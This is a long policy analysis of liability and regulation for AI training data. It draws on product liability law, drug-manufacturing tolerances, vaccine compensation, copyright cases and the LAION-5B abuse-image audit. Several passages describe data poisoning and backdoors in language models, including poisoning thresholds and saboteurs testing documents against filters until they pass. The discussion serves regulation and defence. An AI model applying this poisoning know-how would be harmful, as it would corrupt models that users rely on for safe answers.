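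The directive settles an old doubt by making software a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Its preamble, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that sells someone else's AI agent under its own brand is also liable, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developers supply non-commercially, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), but supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial.

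Information, however, is not a product, and this could be the main dispute over the leaflet. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the European Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the newspaper was not a defective product.

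A chatbot's developer would compare the wrong dose to the newspaper's mistake. The family would reply that they are suing over software built to produce answers, not over a piece of text. The family seems to have the better argument, since a directive that covers AI systems would achieve little if it excluded the text they produce. A firm that only sells data sets could argue more plausibly than the developer that it supplies information.

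The directive covers only some kinds of harm. It still covers physical injury, such as a child's overdose. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) lists psychological harm, property damage of any amount, and lost or corrupted data among the harms now covered. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves, so an unfair credit score or a copied novel would not qualify.

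### The defence under the new directive

The development risk defence remains, but a manufacturer that still controls its product can use it only if scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect at any time during the period of control, not just on the day of release. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and can update it keeps control for as long as it offers the service. If in March researchers publish a way to find a certain kind of backdoor, the company can't defend itself in June by arguing that nobody knew how to find it in January.

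The defence should fail for the leaflet even if a court adopts the more lenient Dutch reading. A pharmacist who read the page would see the mistake at once. The developer missed it because reading a billion documents costs too much, and the defence covers only defects that no one knew how to detect. The infected blood was different because no expert could have recognised it before a test existed.

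A poisoned document that looks harmless to every reader and every program would be a closer match to contaminated blood. Under Burton's reading, the developer would be liable because Souly and colleagues, among others, have shown that poisoning is possible. Under the Dutch reading, the developer would avoid liability if nobody could have identified that document. The developer would have a stronger defence if no researcher had yet described the form of attack. It could not otherwise rely on the sabotage, since the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone else's act contributed to the harm.

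A country that already excludes the defence may continue to do so, and Finland, which has long excluded it, plans to. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, some of them with exceptions for particular sectors. Any country may remove it for specific categories of products if it meets certain conditions and notifies the Commission. In principle, a government could therefore make AI developers liable even for risks nobody had imagined, while manufacturers of other products kept the defence.

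Many countries are late putting the directive into national law. Around August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. Northern Ireland must also apply the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, but the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

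The delays matter because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. If a country misses the deadline, an injured family must rely on existing national law, which the country's courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Even after the country has implemented the directive, the family will have to prove that the chatbot was defective and caused the injury, though the directive makes this easier by letting courts order disclosure and presume some facts.

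### Product liability bills in the United States

American courts have no general rule on whether AI is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the court let a mother's negligence claim proceed. It also treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A developer sued over a wrong dose would try to argue that the claim is about expressed ideas rather than a defect.

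The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law, removing much of the doubt about whether product liability covers them. A business that uses a system would also be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. A clinic that fine-tuned a chatbot on its own records could then be responsible for mistakes in those records.

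The bill would allow separate claims for negligence and strict liability, but it would not settle how to classify a poisoned document. The strict liability claim, which covers products in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition, resembles the rule the Illinois court applied to blood, but judges would still have to decide whether undetected poison makes a model defective in that sense.

Other bills cover less of the problem. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act, which concerns AI agents, might not apply to a chatbot that only answers a question, and Hawley and Murphy's proposal covers only hacking. None of these bills includes anything like a blood shield statute for medical AI, although developers could make the same argument that Colorado's legislature accepted, that liability without fault might keep a useful medical product from patients. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that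 Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when the new Congress begins.

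## Can a tolerance stand in for a guarantee? Drug manufacturing

No factory can make a perfectly pure drug, so for many impurities regulators set a tolerance, a maximum amount that the law accepts. A manufacturer that stays within it has achieved the required result, even though the drug is not pure. Some hazards can't be measured well enough by testing the product. Testing a vial for microbes uses it up, for example, so a manufacturer can't test every vial it sells. In these cases, regulators concentrate on how the factory makes the drug.

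### How much of a carcinogen a pill may contain

Chemical reactions leave traces of other substances in every drug, and some of these damage DNA and may cause cancer. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023), its edition of an international guideline, accepts up to 1.5 micrograms a day of most of these DNA-damaging substances. In theory, taking that amount every day for life would cause cancer in one in 100,000 people. That is ten extra cases per million people, of whom more than 300,000 would get cancer anyway.

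Nobody has observed a risk as small as one in 100,000, so toxicologists extrapolate from the daily dose that causes tumours in half of a group of laboratory animals. They assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. A risk of one half is 50,000 times as large, so they divide the dose by 50,000.

For example, NDMA, a chemical that also occurs in smoked meat, causes tumours in half of laboratory rats at a daily dose of about 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a person weighing 50 kilograms, that dose is 4.8 milligrams a day. Dividing it by 50,000 gives a limit of 96 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day.

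The guideline calls the one-in-100,000 figure a "highly hypothetical concept" and states that the true risk is much lower. The tolerance is therefore a cautious convention rather than a measurement. It also depends on the patient. People who take a drug for a short time may receive more of an impurity each day, and the guideline does not apply to drugs for advanced cancer.

### The valsartan recalls

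NDMA is a nitrosamine, one of a family of chemicals that the guideline treats as too potent for the general limit. In 2018 regulators found NDMA in valsartan, a blood pressure drug, and manufacturers in many countries recalled their products. Much of the contaminated ingredient came from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company whose revised manufacturing process had created NDMA as a by-product.

The factory's ordinary purity tests had not detected the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Control of Nitrosamine Impurities in Human Drugs* (2024) explains that routine tests are unlikely to detect nitrosamines, and that they may be present in one batch but not the next.

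American and European regulators estimated the harm differently. According to Pink Sheet's *The Reaction To Valsartan Impurities* (2019), the FDA put the extra cancer risk from four years of exposure to NDMA at 12.5 in 100,000, while the European agency put it at 8. The European agency added 22 in 100,000 for a second nitrosamine, NDEA. The combined risk of 30 in 100,000 is small compared with the ordinary risk of cancer, but it is 30 times the guideline's limit.

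The FDA now recommends limits of 96 nanograms a day for NDMA and 26.5 for NDEA. For nitrosamines that nobody has studied properly, it predicts potency from chemical structure and sets limits between 26.5 and 1,500 nanograms. Elder, Johnson and Snodin argue in *Tolerability of Risk* that regulators have become too strict, seeking nitrosamine limits well below doses that they long regarded as virtually safe.

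The FDA temporarily relaxes its limits when enforcing them could cause a shortage. Its *CDER Nitrosamine Impurity Acceptable Intake Limits* gave these figures in February 2026, and the agency planned to reassess the interim ones by 1 August.

| Drug | Recommended limit (nanograms a day) | Interim limit (nanograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine, an antidepressant | 100 | 7,200 |
| Ciprofloxacin tablets, an antibiotic | 1,500 | 12,000 |
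| Rifampin, for tuberculosis | 400 | 3,000 |
| Nortriptyline capsules, an antidepressant | 26.5 | 600 |

The interim limit for fluoxetine is 72 times the recommended one. If the risk is proportional to the dose, three years at that level would cause about three extra cancers per 100,000 patients. Cutting off people's antidepressants could easily do more harm, so the FDA's flexibility makes sense. But a regulator that set a limit for training data should expect the same pressure to relax it whenever it threatened a widely used model.

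### Why testing 20 vials proves little

An injection should contain no living microbes. To check a batch, a laboratory typically incubates the contents of 20 units in a nutrient broth, after which those units cannot be used. The formula for sampling web documents also gives the chance of finding contamination.

| Share of the batch contaminated | Chance that 20 units include a contaminated one |
|---|---|
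| 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| One in a million | 0.002% |

Prince warns in *USP Sterility Test* that false negatives are highly probable. The FDA's guidance on sterile manufacturing gives the example of a batch of 10,000 units, 0.1% of them contaminated, which would pass the test 98% of the time.

Testing a larger sample doesn't solve the problem. To have a 95% chance of finding contamination at a rate of one in a million, a laboratory would have to test, and so destroy, about three million units. The FDA acknowledged in 2012 that nobody can practically demonstrate that a batch is absolutely sterile without destroying all of it. *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, from USP, the body that publishes official American drug standards, therefore defines a batch as sterile if the likelihood that any unit is contaminated is acceptably remote.

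When manufacturers sterilise a product in its final container, they usually aim for at most a one-in-a-million chance that a unit contains a living microbe. They support that figure by measuring how fast heat kills microbes. Suppose each minute of steam kills 90% of a very hardy type of bacterial spore, and a container starts with a million spores. After six minutes, one spore survives on average. After six more, the expected average is one spore per million containers. Technicians can observe the first part of this decline and extrapolate the rest.

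Each minute of steam kills roughly the same share of the remaining spores. Running text through 12 web filters would not remove the same share of the remaining unwanted documents each time, because the filters tend to miss the same ones.

The heat would ruin some drugs, so manufacturers sterilise the ingredients and containers separately and combine them in a very clean room. They test this process by filling containers with nutrient broth instead of the drug and watching for growth. If nothing grows in 5,000 containers, they can be 95% confident that the contamination rate is below 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. This evidence is far weaker than the steam calculation. Regulators accept it, along with close monitoring of the air, surfaces and staff, because patients need these drugs and no better method is available for many of them.

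### Proving that a process works

FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) starts from the principle that inspecting and testing products cannot by itself ensure their quality. Manufacturers must have scientific evidence that their process consistently makes good products. The guidance describes three stages:

1. In process design, the manufacturer works out what could vary, how much it matters and how to control it.
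2. In process qualification, the manufacturer checks the building and equipment, then shows that the whole process works under commercial conditions. It should finish this before it sells anything.
3. In continued process verification, the manufacturer keeps collecting data during routine production to see whether the process is drifting.

This is a demanding form of management-based regulation. The manufacturer chooses the process but has to prove that it works. When a batch fails, FDA rules also require the manufacturer to investigate any other batches the same problem may have affected, including those already on sale.

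An AI developer could validate its filtering in much the same way. During design, it would identify how bad documents might enter, such as through comment sections. To qualify the process, it would mix marked bad documents into a trial collection, run every filter and count how many of the marked documents remained. It would repeat the test whenever it collected new data or changed a filter.

If the filters caught all of 3,000 marked documents, the developer could be 95% confident that the filters miss fewer than 0.1% of documents of that kind. At that rate, if there were 250 poisoned documents, fewer than one would get through on average. This test is far more informative than reading 3,000 random documents from the finished collection, which would almost certainly include none of the 250.

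But the result would apply only to documents like the ones in the test. Manufacturers test steam on unusually heat-resistant spores, so killing those is good evidence that the steam will kill weaker microbes. A saboteur, however, can try drafts against similar filters and publish the ones that pass. Developers would therefore need outside experts to write new test documents regularly, and even then a validated filter would be reliable mainly against errors and known attacks.

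### When a pure drug breaks the law

A drug can be illegal in the United States even if it contains nothing harmful. Under 21 U.S.C. 351(a)(2)(B), a drug counts as adulterated if the manufacturer's methods, facilities or controls do not conform to current good manufacturing practice. An inspector has to prove only that the methods were deficient, so a company that skipped validation would break this rule even if every tablet were perfect.

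Other parts of the same section impose outcome duties. A drug is also adulterated if its purity falls below the official standard, or below what the manufacturer claims for it, even if the factory is well run. Manufacturers can comply because the official standards contain tolerances. A law on training data could similarly combine the two kinds of duty by penalising poor filtering, whether or not anyone found a bad document, and separately penalising any collection that exceeded a stated maximum of bad documents.

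Managers can be criminally liable too. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found signs of rodents on two visits to a Baltimore warehouse of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain. The government prosecuted both the company and its president, John Park, who said he had relied on capable subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250. The prosecution had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, not that he intended it or knew about it.

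The case concerned food, but the same statute covers drugs. The Court allowed a defence, because the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible". If a manager presents evidence that they were powerless to prevent the violation, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were not. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented over the judge's instructions to the jury, thought the majority's standard was really "the language of negligence".

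The impossibility defence is narrow. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds had got into a food warehouse in Hawaii. A federal appeals court rejected the defence because a wire cage around the food, which was not a new idea, would have kept the birds out.

If a law made it an offence to train on any false medical text, the head of an AI company would argue that compliance was impossible, and a prosecutor would reply that the company could have used only licensed medical references. The court would then face the same arguments as in a negligence case. A stated tolerance would avoid some of that argument if careful companies could meet it.

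### The adulterant that passed the tests

Heparin prevents blood clots, and manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. In late 2007 and early 2008, American patients began having sudden allergic reactions and dangerous falls in blood pressure after receiving it. By April 2008 the FDA had received reports of 81 deaths since the start of 2007 among heparin patients with such symptoms. These reports don't prove that the drug caused each death.

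The FDA found that a foreign substance, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, made up 5% to 20% of the active ingredient in early samples of contaminated heparin. The agency traced the contaminated heparin to 12 Chinese companies and found it had reached 11 countries. The contaminant does not occur naturally in pigs and cost far less to make than heparin, so investigators suspected that someone had added it for profit.

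The standard test measured whether a sample slowed clotting, which the adulterant also did. Limits on known impurities didn't help because nobody had thought to set one for this substance. The FDA had also approved a Chinese plant without inspecting it, after confusing it with another plant that had a similar name. The uninspected plant supplied Baxter, the main American seller affected.

In March 2008 the FDA published two tests that could distinguish the adulterant from heparin, and the official standard soon required them. A 2012 statute added the safety of raw materials to the definition of good manufacturing practice. The following year, the FDA advised manufacturers to test crude heparin for the adulterant and to confirm which species it came from.

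Deliberate data poisoning resembles the adulteration of heparin more than the contamination of valsartan. Someone who knows the test can make a document that passes it, just as whoever adulterated the heparin passed the test by using a substance that slowed clotting. Records of where each document came from would help, but they are less conclusive than records showing that heparin came from pigs, because an apparently reputable web page may contain a stranger's comment. Developers also have no equivalent of the new heparin tests, which could show that a sample contained something other than heparin, because false text is made of the same words as true text.

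### Paying for injuries from a properly made vaccine

Even a properly made vaccine injures a few people. In the early 1980s, American parents brought a growing number of lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three domestic manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The act set up a compensation program, funded by a tax on each dose, and families file claims in a special federal court. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. If an injury appears on an official table and began within the period listed there, the court presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the family must prove causation.

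In return, the Act protects manufacturers from liability for unavoidable side effects if they prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. Families must go to the special court first, but they can reject its decision and bring an ordinary lawsuit within those limits.

Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a vaccination in 1992. After the special court rejected her claim, her parents sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled six to two that the Act bars all claims over a vaccine's design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that this left nobody responsible for making manufacturers adopt safer designs.

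Her concern applies to AI too. A developer that paid a fixed levy and could not be sued over its design would have little financial reason to develop better filters. A levy that varied with each developer's record would help. The Act still lets families sue over manufacturing defects, such as a contaminated batch. If Congress copied the scheme for medical chatbots, lawyers would argue again over whether a false leaflet in the training data counts as a manufacturing defect.

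A fund could pay such families without anyone judging the filters. If one in ten million questions about medicine doses led to an injury costing $200,000, a levy of two cents per question would cover the payments. But nobody knows the real rate. An injury table would also be much harder to write for chatbots, which can give bad advice about anything and do not produce a recognisable set of symptoms within a few days.

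The Act's protection also depends on regulation by the FDA, which licenses each vaccine before sale and can act against a badly run factory. No American agency approves general chatbots, so protecting their developers from lawsuits would remove one reason to take care without replacing it.

### What a tolerance for training data would need

The limit for NDMA depends on laboratories being able to measure how much of the chemical a pill contains, and on the assumption that risk rises steadily with the dose. Training data often doesn't meet these conditions. For backdoors, the experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so cutting the number of poisoned documents from 500 to 250 might bring no benefit.

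Developers can contaminate small models on purpose and measure the effect, much as toxicologists give chemicals to rats. Graf and colleagues' experiment, in which poison made up 0.1% of the training text, gives one point on a dose-response curve. Regulators could ask for many more, covering different faults and model sizes. They would then have to extrapolate to the largest models, which might learn from fewer examples than small ones do. Drug regulators also extrapolate a long way, but they know their method usually overstates the risk, whereas nobody knows whether extrapolating from small models does.

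Any limits should also reflect how much harm each fault can do. The FDA sets limits for individual nitrosamines according to their potency, and these limits differ by a factor of more than 50. China's 96% pass mark for training data counts every kind of failure equally, and no published harm curve supports it.

Tolerances make the most sense for countable faults whose effects build up gradually, such as wrong labels on a set of scans with known biopsy results. For planted text, regulators would do better to require evidence about the process, as drug regulators do for sterile injections.

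### What the FDA asks about AI devices

The FDA already reviews some products that learn from data, including software that looks for tumours in scans. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. Taylor (2026) reported in October that the agency had made finishing the guidance a priority for the next 12 months (*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

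The draft asks manufacturers to explain where their data came from, how they cleaned and labelled it, and how they established the correct answers, and to keep the test data separate from the training data. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, a law firm's summary, adds that developers are expected to test performance across representative patient groups and watch for deterioration after release.

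The draft sets no maximum error rate for training data. A manufacturer instead has to show how well the finished device works, for example by comparing its results with biopsies. This is sensible because a few wrong labels may have no effect on a tumour detector, and a perfectly labelled set may still produce a bad one if it leaves out some patients. Testing the finished product works less well for a chatbot, which can answer far more questions than anyone could test.

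The FDA has not yet decided how to handle such systems. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper contains 26 questions and is not even draft guidance. Any resulting rules would probably not apply to a general chatbot that its developer does not market for medical use, so they might never cover the family in the example.

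One problem in the paper also arose with heparin. A company may build a medical device on a model that another company trained, and RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA lists limited visibility into such models among the risks. The agency suggests that the model's developer voluntarily give it a confidential file. According to HLTH (2026), the file could cover training methods, known limitations, safety measures and healthcare-specific tests. Device makers could then refer to it in their own applications.

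Drug suppliers have long used similar files, but drug manufacturers can't rely on paperwork alone. They must test samples of the ingredients they receive, and they may trust a supplier's test results only after confirming they are reliable. A device maker can test the model it buys but not the data behind it. Only the FDA would see the file, so the agency would have to do that checking itself. It could start by asking developers to run marked bad documents through their filters and include the results in the file, and by sending some documents of its own.

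## Should some content be barred outright? Copyrighted works and child abuse images

Article 7 of China's measures on generative AI, in AGORA's copy, forbids providers from infringing intellectual property but requires only "effective measures" on accuracy. If a provider chooses its sources carefully but still trains on a pirated encyclopedia that contains mistakes, it may therefore break the copyright rule while complying with the accuracy rule.

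Courts can enforce even an absolute rule by ordering a company to take precautions. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose AI service drew pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It ordered the company to stop the service from producing them, for example by filtering keywords. When it awarded 10,000 yuan, the court considered whether the company had been careless, and noted that the service had no complaints channel or warnings to users. It refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data because the company had not trained the model itself.

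Copyrighted works and child abuse images are the main kinds of content for which the law still imposes outcome duties.

### Infringement without fault

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a story or takes a photograph, so most of the recent text on the web belongs to somebody. Copying it infringes copyright unless the owner agrees or the law makes an exception. The copier's care doesn't matter, so a developer can infringe even if it bought the data set from a supplier who falsely claimed to hold all the licences.

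Fault can still affect what the developer owes. German courts can order an innocent infringer to stop, but they award damages only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. In the United States, owners who registered their works in time can claim damages without proving loss, normally between $750 and $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing.

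The exceptions also differ from country to country. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that Japan broadly allows training on copyrighted works, Singapore allows it if the developer had lawful access, and South Korean guidelines call for permission. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of material to find patterns. The exception covers only works the developer can lawfully access, and owners can opt out of commercial mining by saying so in a form that software can read. American courts instead decide whether a use is fair, based on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market.

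Copyrighted material is hard to filter. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that databases of copyrighted works are incomplete and scattered across countries, and that copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts.

### How the developer got the book

A developer has much more control over where it gets its books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup held that the training was "justified as fair use", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). He also allowed Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded millions of other books from pirate sites to build a permanent library, and he did not accept that as fair use.

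Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) explains that later using some of the pirated copies for training could not excuse the original piracy. According to Fortune's *AI training is fair use, federal judge rules* (2025), Judge Alsup wrote that buying a book Anthropic had already stolen "will not absolve it of liability for the theft", though the purchase might reduce the damages.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Another judge gave final approval in July 2026, and ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Statutory damages could have ranged from about $360 million, at $750 a book, to $72 billion if the court had found every infringement wilful. Because the case settled, no appeal court has reviewed Alsup's distinction between training and piracy.

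If those books had cost $20 each, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each for under $10 million. That makes an outcome duty on acquisition look reasonable, at least for books that a developer deliberately downloads from a pirate library. The duty is harder to meet when a crawler picks up a chapter that someone pasted into a forum.

### Song lyrics inside a model

Lawfully obtained text can still lead to infringement if the model memorises it, meaning it can reproduce the text nearly word for word. GEMA, which licenses music in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT supplied large parts of the lyrics when users simply asked for them.

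OpenAI argued that its models contain patterns learned from all their training data, not copies of particular songs. The Regional Court of Munich rejected this defence on 11 November 2025. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), which translates parts of the judgment, the court didn't think it mattered how memorisation works. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the model to have reproduced them by coincidence, so they were "reproducibly contained in the model", and that made the model itself a copy.

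The exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied it to copies made while assembling the training data but not to the training itself. The court reasoned that extracting grammar and word patterns is analysis, but that taking in whole lyrics goes beyond analysis. It also refused to blame the users, because their prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the data and designed the models.

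The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany, to disclose how it had used them and what it had earned, and to pay damages of an amount still to be set. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a case summary, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against Suno, whose software generates music. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) describes how GEMA entered simple prompts between 4 and 176 times each and documented the outputs that most resembled six well-known songs. Suno had circumvented YouTube's technical protection to take the recordings. The mining exception requires lawful access, so this gave the court a further reason to reject it.

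Developers will find it hard to prepare for repeated prompting. Suppose a model reproduces a song once in every 176 attempts. A developer that tried the prompt ten times would have about a 94% chance of never seeing the song, but if users made a million such requests, the model would reproduce it thousands of times.

Courts elsewhere have reached different results, largely because the evidence was different.

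| Case | Evidence of memorisation | Result on copyright |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich, 2025 | Simple prompts produced large parts of the lyrics | OpenAI liable for copies in the models and the outputs; under appeal |
| *GEMA v Suno*, Munich, 2026 | Simple prompts produced recognisable songs | Suno liable, even for training in the United States; not final as of August 2026 |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI*, London, 2025 | None for any of the works in dispute | The model was not an infringing copy; under appeal |
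| *Kadrey v Meta*, California, 2025 | An expert could extract no more than 50 words and punctuation marks | Fair use, on the evidence the authors presented |

In the Getty case, the judge accepted that the model could not contain all its training images. The data set took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much as the model's parameters, which took up 3.44 gigabytes. But a model that can't memorise everything may still memorise a few works, particularly ones that appear many times in its data. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates, though nobody can yet promise that a large model has memorised nothing.

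Developers can also compare each answer with a list of known lyrics and block any match. That would prevent infringing outputs, but if the Munich court is right, the lyrics memorised in the model would still infringe copyright, and a developer could owe damages even for lyrics that no customer saw.

### Best efforts for platforms and for AI developers

European copyright law is more forgiving to websites such as YouTube, where users upload the material. Under Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, a platform is liable for infringing uploads unless it can show that it:

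- made best efforts to get permission from the owner;
- made best efforts to block specific works about which the owner had supplied the necessary information;
- acted quickly when an owner complained, and made best efforts to keep the work from reappearing.

The effort the platform must make depends partly on its size, its audience and the cost of suitable tools. If it does everything required and still misses a pirated song, it is not liable for that upload.

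Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the blocking duties, arguing that they threatened freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19, 2022), the court upheld them, while accepting that large platforms would in practice have to filter uploads automatically. It ruled out filters that can't adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. It also held that a platform can't be required to block an upload if it would have to make an independent legal assessment to know that the upload was unlawful.

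The directive also protects lawful uploads such as parodies and quotations. The court read this as requiring platforms to ensure that users can post such material, whereas their duty to copyright owners requires only an effort. Platforms can meet both duties by blocking clear matches and leaving doubtful uploads online, but some infringing material will then remain.

For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise not to bypass paywalls. They also promise to skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial pirates, and to obey robots.txt, a file that states which pages of a website crawlers may copy. A developer can achieve these results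 because it controls its own crawler. It has less control over infringing outputs, and for those signatories promise only appropriate and proportionate safeguards.

Kyrychenko and colleagues criticise the checks on these promises. They say that developers describe their own filtering and that the regulator verifies it only after someone detects or reports an infringement. They also point out that signing the code doesn't prevent copyright owners from suing. According to Simmons & Simmons, Suno argued that complying with the AI Act was enough, but the Munich court replied that this would leave owners "without recourse".

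Suppose a video platform and an AI company run equally good checks and both miss the same pirated song. The platform escapes liability, but the AI company infringes if its model can reproduce the song. This difference is partly justified because the platform's users decide what to upload, while the AI company selects its own training data. Although nobody selects a billion web pages one at a time, the company did decide to copy that many.

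An adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union has now proposed a standard closer to the one for platforms, in the court's first case on generative AI. *Like Company v Google* concerns a Hungarian publisher's complaint about the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves a news article and repeats its wording so closely that users no longer need the original. According to the court's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the provider would be responsible if such use was inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken adequate measures to counter it credibly and effectively.

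That test would make the provider's precautions relevant to its liability. It applies to articles that a chatbot fetches from the web while answering, not to works it memorised in training, though a court could extend the reasoning. Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He added that the mining exception generally allows training. Szpunar (2026) warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. The judges don't have to follow his advice and have not yet ruled.

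### Promising to pay

Companies that sell AI can't promise that no output will infringe copyright, but they can offer an indemnity, which is a promise to pay if one does. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced copyright indemnities in 2023, mainly for paying business customers. If a songwriter sues an advertising agency over a jingle the software generated, the AI company pays for the agency's defence and any damages.

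A customer typically loses the promised protection if it switched off the vendor's filters or deliberately tried to copy a protected work. These conditions limit the vendor's payments to failures it had some chance of preventing, and give customers a reason to keep the filters on.

An indemnity resembles a seller's guarantee against hidden defects, because the customer doesn't have to prove the vendor was careless. The vendor can afford this if claims are rare enough to predict. If 100,000 customers produced five claims a year at $2 million each, the cost would be $100 per customer a year.

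The songwriter has no rights under this contract, but benefits from having a rich company pay the agency's bills. An indemnity also can't protect the agency from an order to withdraw its advertisement. It would be even less useful for child abuse images, because a customer can't transfer a prison sentence to the vendor.

### What researchers found in LAION-5B

In 2022 LAION, a German nonprofit, published LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion image links with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the index for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

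The search had to work without anyone at Stanford looking at the pictures. Thiel first used LAION's safety scores to pick the links most likely to lead to sexual images. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, then converted each picture into a numerical fingerprint and compared it with the fingerprints of abuse images that investigators had already identified. Thiel also looked for entries that closely resembled the matches, and child protection specialists in Canada helped verify the findings.

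He found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered the total an undercount because many links no longer worked and the fingerprint lists cover only known images. The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million entries, so a random sample of 10,000 entries would have had only about a 0.6% chance of including one.

LAION took the index offline in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study, by matching links and fingerprints against lists from child protection organisations, without opening the images. It thought many of these links were already dead.

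The new version still has about 5.5 billion entries, so the known abuse images could be removed without making the index much less useful. But the cleaning did not affect models already trained on the old index or copies of it on other people's computers.

### Why a ban can discourage developers from looking

Possessing child abuse images is a crime, but in the United States prosecutors must prove that the defendant possessed them knowingly. English law gives a defence to someone who had not seen an image and had no cause to suspect what it was. These limits protect people from prison for something they knew nothing about, but they also give developers a reason not to find out what their training data contains.

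A developer that scans its data and gets 3,000 likely matches can no longer claim ignorance. Its staff can't safely open the pictures to see which matches are false alarms, and the developer can't keep them to train a better detector. American law has a defence for people who promptly destroy or report what they find, but only if they had fewer than three images. A competitor that never scanned could truthfully say it knew of nothing illegal. Federal law requires online services to report abuse images they know about, but doesn't require them to search.

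The Stanford study makes it harder for developers who copy billions of pictures from the web to plead ignorance, since a court may now ask why they didn't suspect a problem. It would still be better to protect developers who check their data for child abuse images. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill to do this on 22 July 2025. The Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) quotes Cornyn as saying that technology companies are "often unwittingly" giving offenders the tools to make such images.

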